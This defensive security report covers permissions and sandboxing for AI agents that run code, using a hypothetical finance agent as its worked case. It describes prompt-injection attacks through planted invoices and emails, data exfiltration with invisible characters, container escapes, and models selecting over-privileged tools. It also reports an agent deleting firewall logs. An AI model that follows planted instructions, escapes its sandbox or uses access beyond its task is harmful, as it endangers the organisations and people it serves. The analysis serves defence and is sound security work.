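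A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) looked for the minimum permissions that various tasks need on Microsoft Graph, which gives software access to Microsoft's online services. For 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks, it found several minimal sets that allowed different operations, compared with 3.2% on Google's services. Ranking permissions by danger doesn't always show which set to choose, because Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 11 endpoints and one that reaches 355.

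Developers and users are also under pressure to grant too many permissions, because a missing permission causes a visible failure while an unnecessary one usually causes no problem. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills (packages of instructions and code that extend an agent) and confirmed that 6,590 accessed data or took actions beyond what the user's task required.

Models often choose a more powerful tool than the task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models did this more than 30% of the time. Models do it more often after a temporary failure, according to a benchmark described in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026).

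Existing defences leave much of this excess in place. *Ajar* (2026) compared them with an ideal grant that allows only the exact calls and arguments a task needs. The defences that came closest to allowing all the necessary work still left open more than 40 times as much unneeded privilege. An allowlist of tool names is especially loose, because an agent that needs to send one email gets permission to email anyone.

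These findings are a reason not to let the model decide what the agent can access, and to grant access through the user's ordinary actions where possible. When the accountant uploads a spreadsheet, the agent gets access to that file, and nobody has to predict which file it will need. Progent helps in a similar way by automatically narrowing the agent's rights as the task becomes clearer. Neither method works well for a long, open-ended task, where someone eventually has to approve broader access.

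### Harm within the grant

An attacker can also misuse rights that the task needs. For example, an attacker can make the spreadsheet agent write a false summary under any policy that lets it write a summary. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope, along with attempts to make an agent prefer one product among several valid choices. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant whose job includes looking up information and replying to email answers a message from an attacker. Hidden text in the message causes the assistant to look up confidential information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters.

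Narrower grants can reduce this harm but not eliminate it. An assistant that can search only the current project's messages has less to leak, and a payment tool with a £50 limit can't empty an account. A narrow grant is useful even when an attack succeeds, because a false sales figure is easier to recover from than a stolen company password. Someone still has to check the result when an error would do serious harm.

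### What nobody has measured yet

The published tests provide little evidence about how well narrow grants work for execution helpers in daily use. AgentDojo includes nothing like a public server that runs Python for strangers, and TACIT's trials measured whether secrets leaked, not whether an attacker could take over the host. A direct test would give attackers several weeks to attack both versions of the spreadsheet agent and adapt to each defence.

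The human effort required is equally uncertain. TACIT's reusable library has about 1,000 lines of code, and each new set of tools in its customer service tests needed a few hundred more. But nobody has reported how long developers take to maintain these narrow permissions as their products change. It would be particularly useful to know how often users respond to a refused action by granting access to everything. A company could find out by recording each agent's permissions on its first day and again six months later, then comparing both with the permissions it had actually used.

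## Which attacks each control stops

Logins, code checks, isolation and narrow permissions each fail to stop some attacks. Adding them one at a time to the same server shows which of the remaining attacks each control stops, and whether any control makes another unnecessary.

Suppose a company runs an agent for its finance staff. Employees upload spreadsheets and suppliers' invoices, and the agent analyses them, looks up orders in a database and pays suppliers. It does all this through two tools that run any Python code or shell command, as AgentScope's did. The tools run under the server's account, and the server's environment variables hold the database password and the payment service key. The server answers anyone who sends it a chat message.

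Three people want to misuse it:

- A stranger can reach the server over the network but has no account.
- An outsider sends the company an invoice with hidden instructions, and an honest employee later asks the agent about it.
- A malicious employee has an account and can type anything into the chat.

The table shows what each attacker can still do as the company adds new controls to the earlier ones. It assumes that the model does whatever the attacker wants.

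| Control added | Stranger | Outsider with a planted invoice | Malicious employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Run any program with the server's rights | The same | The same |
| Login and per-user authorization | Look for a stolen token or an unprotected route | Run any program | Run any program, whatever their own rights |
| Argument checks | No change | Run programs the checks miss | The same, with more chances to retry |
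| Isolated process without network | No change | Read the keys, but struggle to send them out | Have the agent print the keys in the chat |
| Environment without secrets | No change | Falsify the answer or leave a harmful output file | Waste computing time |
| Narrow tools in place of the shell | No change | Also misuse the honest employee's right to see orders and pay suppliers | Also misuse their own rights |
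| Approval for payments | No change | Get a false payment through if the approver is fooled | Get one through if a colleague is fooled or helps |
| Logging | No change | The same, but leave evidence | The same, under their own name |

The later controls still matter against the stranger, because a stranger who steals a token can do what an employee can, and one who emails an invoice can do what the outsider can.

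### From a login to an empty environment

The login blocks the stranger on every route it covers. Per-user authorization should also restrict the employee, but it has little effect while the agent can still run shell commands. The company can bar a junior clerk from making payments, but the clerk can ask the agent to run a command that reads the payment key. The agent is then a confused deputy, because it uses its own access on behalf of a clerk who lacks that access.

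*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives a similar example. An agent that installs software patches has broad permission to write files. An employee outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

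Authorization can still reduce how many people could do this, if the company removes the helpers for employees who don't need them. The server also has to check rights at every request. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent keeps using permission decisions it stored at start-up, so an attacker who takes over one of its components can reach account functions that needed a fresh check.

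Next, the company adds an allowlist for shell commands and a denylist for Python. Both remaining attackers lose their simplest attacks, but a denylist can still let a lot through, as MS-Agent's did. The malicious employee has an advantage because they see each refusal in the chat and can reword the request. The outsider normally has to write the invoice without seeing what the checks reject, unless the company uses a public framework that the outsider can test themselves.

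The company then runs both helpers in a new container for each request. The container has the uploaded file, an empty output folder and no network connection. If the developers also copy the server's environment variables into it, as AgentScope's Python helper did with its new process, the container also holds the keys. It is then still fair protection against the outsider, whose code can read the keys but has no direct way to send them anywhere. It is poor protection against the employee, who can have the agent print the keys and then use the payment key from another computer.

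Injected code may escape a badly configured container. In the talk *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes an attack in which Auto-GPT read a malicious web page and ran the attacker's commands inside Docker. Those commands then used configuration mistakes to reach the host.

Removing the keys from the container blocks the employee's attack. With the controls so far, code from either attacker can do little except spoil its own results or use up computing time. But the agent also can't look up orders or pay anyone, because both need a key and a network connection. These controls could be enough for a company that mainly wants spreadsheets analysed.

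### Restoring lookups and payments

Narrow tools let the agent do those two jobs again, so this is the only row where the attackers gain something. The `find_order` tool accepts an order number, and `request_payment` accepts an invoice identifier. Both run in a separate service that holds the keys and checks the employee's rights on every call, so a clerk who can't make payments can't get the agent to make one.

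The outsider can still exploit an honest employee's right to make payments. Hidden text in an invoice might cause the agent to pay it at once. If the service takes bank details only from the company's register of suppliers, the outsider can't direct the money to a new account. A registered supplier who inflates a bill could still receive too much.

Argument checks work well here because an order number has a known format. Velida's *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents* describes a health-tracking chatbot that uses such checks. Its 12 tools can only read data. They reject anything that isn't a valid date and limit a request to 365 days or 50 records. Users can delete a conversation through the website, but the agent has no tool to do so.

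Most of the controls complement one another, but an allowlist of shell commands has nothing to check once the shell is removed. A developer who expects to replace the shell within a month probably shouldn't spend that time perfecting a command checker. A denylist for Python inside the container also adds little, though it might catch a few accidents.

The company next requires a person to approve each payment. The approver must be someone other than the requester, or the malicious employee can approve their own request. The approver also needs the right information. In an example from Sotiropoulos, an attacker corrupts an assistant's memory, the assistant tells a finance worker that a payment has passed the policy checks, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment. The approval page should show the payee, amount and bank details from the payment service, with a link to the original invoice,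 and leave out the agent's opinion.

The company's developers, rather than the model, should decide which actions need approval, because a planted instruction can make the model treat a payment as routine. ASD's ACSC gives the same advice and suggests requiring approval for system resets, outgoing network connections and deleting important records. Employees also shouldn't be able to switch approval off. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that many developers let coding agents run with the developer's full permissions and accept every action automatically.

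Logging comes last in the table because it doesn't block anything, but the company should turn it on first. A malicious employee who knows the log records their name may decide not to attack. For the planted invoice, though, the log would contain the name of the honest employee who asked about it. The log also needs to record which documents the agent had read before each tool call, so an investigator can trace a strange payment to the invoice.

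Neither the agent nor its sandbox should be able to change old log entries. Someone also has to read the log, but ASD's ACSC notes that agents' logs are often long and repetitive, so the company could set alerts for a few events, such as repeated refusals or a first payment to a supplier.

When an alert turns out to be serious, staff need a quick way to stop the agent. ASD (2026) recommended in July that organisations have one. Velida's chatbot has its own identity in Microsoft's login system, separate from the application around it. Disabling that identity stops the login system from issuing tokens to the chatbot, so its tool calls fail while the rest of the application keeps running.

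### A design to build

The company should run the finished server's five main parts under separate accounts, so that an attacker who takes over one doesn't get the others' keys.

| Part | Credentials it holds | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Key for signing session tokens | Each employee's login, on every route |
| Agent process | Key for the model provider, and the current session tokens | Nothing the other parts rely on |
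| Tool service | Database password and payment key | The session token and the employee's rights, on every call |
| Sandbox runner | No company keys | The session token and the owner of each file |
| Sandbox | None | Nothing |

A request to analyse a spreadsheet and pay an invoice goes through these steps:

1. The employee logs in and uploads the files. The gateway stores each file under a random identifier, records its owner, and issues a signed session token that expires after 15 minutes.
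2. The gateway passes the request and the token to the agent process. The framework keeps the token in its own memory and never puts it in the conversation, so the model can't reveal it.
3. The model calls `run_python` with some code and a file identifier. The framework adds the session token after the model's arguments, so the model can't replace it with another value. AgentScope combined the values in the opposite order.
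4. The runner verifies the token and confirms that this employee owns the file. It then starts a container with a read-only copy of the file, an empty output folder, an ordinary user account, no network, and limits on time, memory and processor use. It sets the environment variables from a short fixed list and copies none from the host.
5. The code runs. The runner returns the printed output to the agent, stores any new files under new identifiers, and deletes the container.
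6. The model calls `request_payment`. The tool service checks the employee's rights and saves the payee and amount as a pending payment.
7. A second employee approves the pending payment on a page the agent can't use. The tool service pays exactly what it saved, once.

The model can give the runner only a file identifier, not a path on the host, and the identifier works only with the session token of the employee who owns the file. Microsoft's fix for AutoGen Studio also relied on random identifiers, but each of those works only once because the server deletes the stored settings as soon as a connection uses them.

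Checking rights for each employee takes more work than giving the agent one account. Velida's agent has the same rights whoever starts the session, and all sessions share a cache of recent answers, so one session could receive data fetched for another. Velida considers this acceptable for an application with a single user. On the finance server, the same design could show one employee's orders to another who has no right to see them.

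The design still has two weak points. The agent process holds the tokens of every employee using it, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the framework could act as any of those employees until the tokens expire. Running a separate process for each employee would limit this. The runner also needs permission to start containers, which with Docker usually amounts to control of the machine. It should therefore run on a different machine from the tool service and its keys.

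### What happens when a part fails

Each part needs a rule for the case where a check fails or can't run:

- If the gateway can't verify a login, it rejects the request before the agent starts.
- If an argument is invalid, the tool returns a short error and the model can try again a few times.
- If the tool service can't look up an employee's rights, it refuses the call and doesn't reuse an old answer.
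- If nobody approves a payment within a day, the request expires.
- If the log is unavailable, payments stop until it returns.
- If the sandbox can't start, no code runs. The agent can still look up orders and answer questions that don't need code.

Developers are most likely to get the last rule wrong, because running the code somewhere else keeps the product working. CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) describes an example in CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents. CrewAI's Code Interpreter Tool normally ran Python in a Docker container. When it couldn't reach Docker, it switched to SandboxPython, a restricted Python environment that relied on a list of blocked modules. The list omitted `ctypes`, which lets Python call C functions, so code could use it to escape.

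An attacker who influenced the agent, directly or through planted text, could run code on the host whenever Docker was unavailable. The agent was vulnerable only if its developer had added the tool or turned on code execution. The CERT Coordination Center recorded the escape as CVE-2026-2275 and the failure to check that Docker was still running as CVE-2026-2287.

CrewAI replied that the tool checked for Docker before each run and that its documentation described the fallback. It also acknowledged that the tool switched to the fallback silently and that users might expect Docker's protection throughout. A developer who had read the documentation, installed Docker and tested the agent could still have noticed nothing wrong when Docker later stopped.

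The company first planned to block `ctypes`, add clearer warnings and consider an option to refuse execution when Docker was missing. By May 20 it had removed the whole tool, including the Docker sandbox and the fallback, and was directing developers to external sandboxes. Blocking `ctypes` would have stopped the known escape, but deployers would still have relied on a denylist whenever Docker failed.

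Refusal is the better rule because the rest of the design depends on the sandbox container. The company lets the model write arbitrary Python only because the container limits what the code can reach. Without it, the employee and the outsider would again be near the top of the table.

An attacker needs only a brief sandbox failure. A sandbox that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A malicious employee could send a harmless-looking request every few minutes until one ran on the host. They might not have to wait if they could start enough heavy jobs to overload the container system. If the agent refuses to run code while the sandbox is down, the attack only delays the finance staff, and limits on each employee's use can shorten that delay.

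Some companies may want an override for emergencies. An administrator should have to set it in the server's configuration, and it should expire. The agent should not be able to turn it on, and ordinary users shouldn't see it as a button beside an error message.

CrewAI's other two flaws were exploitable even when Docker was running. A tool for loading JSON files could read any file on the server, and the search tools could fetch addresses on internal networks. CrewAI added shared checks on file paths and web addresses to more than 20 tools, and says current releases fix all four flaws.

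### How the design compares with published guidance

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025) is the most widely used community list of risks for AI agents. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, released it in December 2025 with work from more than 100 contributors. The fifth risk on the list is unexpected code execution. OWASP's advice for that risk, as Velida quotes it, includes sandboxed containers with network limits, no use of the root account, a separate environment for each session, and human approval for runs with extra privileges. All of these measures suit the finance server.

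OWASP also tells developers to ban `eval` in production agents and to use "safe interpreters". The finance server never passes the model's text to `eval` in its own process, but it runs arbitrary Python in a container, and it isn't clear whether OWASP would count that as safe. A developer who reads the rule strictly might replace the Python helper with a few fixed calculations, which would work well if the finance staff ask similar questions every month.

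Like the design, the joint guidance that CISA (2026) announced on May 1 calls for checking authorization at each request, using short-lived credentials, separating agents from one another and keeping logs where agents cannot access them. But it also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is much more cautious than the design. Paying suppliers is hard to describe that way, so a company that followed the guidance closely would leave out `request_payment` and have staff make payments themselves. This would be less convenient, but it would remove the most serious harm that the outsider and the malicious employee could still do.

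The two sources are less clear about failure. OWASP advises developers to "fail secure by default", and Velida's example is a tool that returns a plain error without revealing internal details. This is sensible, but CrewAI's tool could have returned such an error and still run code in the weaker environment. ASD's ACSC wants agents to stop and consult a person when uncertain, but also to keep working in part when something breaks. A developer might read the second request as permission for CrewAI's fallback. The two requests are compatible if the agent keeps only the functions that don't need the missing protection.

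Sotiropoulos recommends approval for each action, whereas ASD's ACSC reserves it for actions that would do serious harm or be hard to reverse. The evidence that people stop reading frequent requests supports the second approach. ASD's ACSC also recommends an allowlist of tools and suggests denylists as guardrails. CERT/CC took a stricter position on MS-Agent. Adding a denylist does no harm, provided nobody removes another control because of it.

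NIST's main contribution to this guidance is its older, more general Zero Trust Architecture, which ASD's ACSC tells organisations to follow. Under it, a system checks each request instead of trusting it because it comes from inside the network. The tool service works this way. In his talk, whose slides NIST hosts, Sotiropoulos argues that zero trust "alone is not enough" for agents. He points to EchoLeak, an attack in which hidden text in an email led Microsoft's Copilot to leak data using the victim's own permissions.

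ASD's ACSC supports its advice with invented scenarios, not measurements, and the research literature doesn't provide those measurements either. Hossain and colleagues found only about three papers on the security of code execution, and across their whole review, papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defences by 3.9 to 1. A company that builds this server should therefore have testers play all three attackers and include a test in which someone stops the container system while the agent is running.
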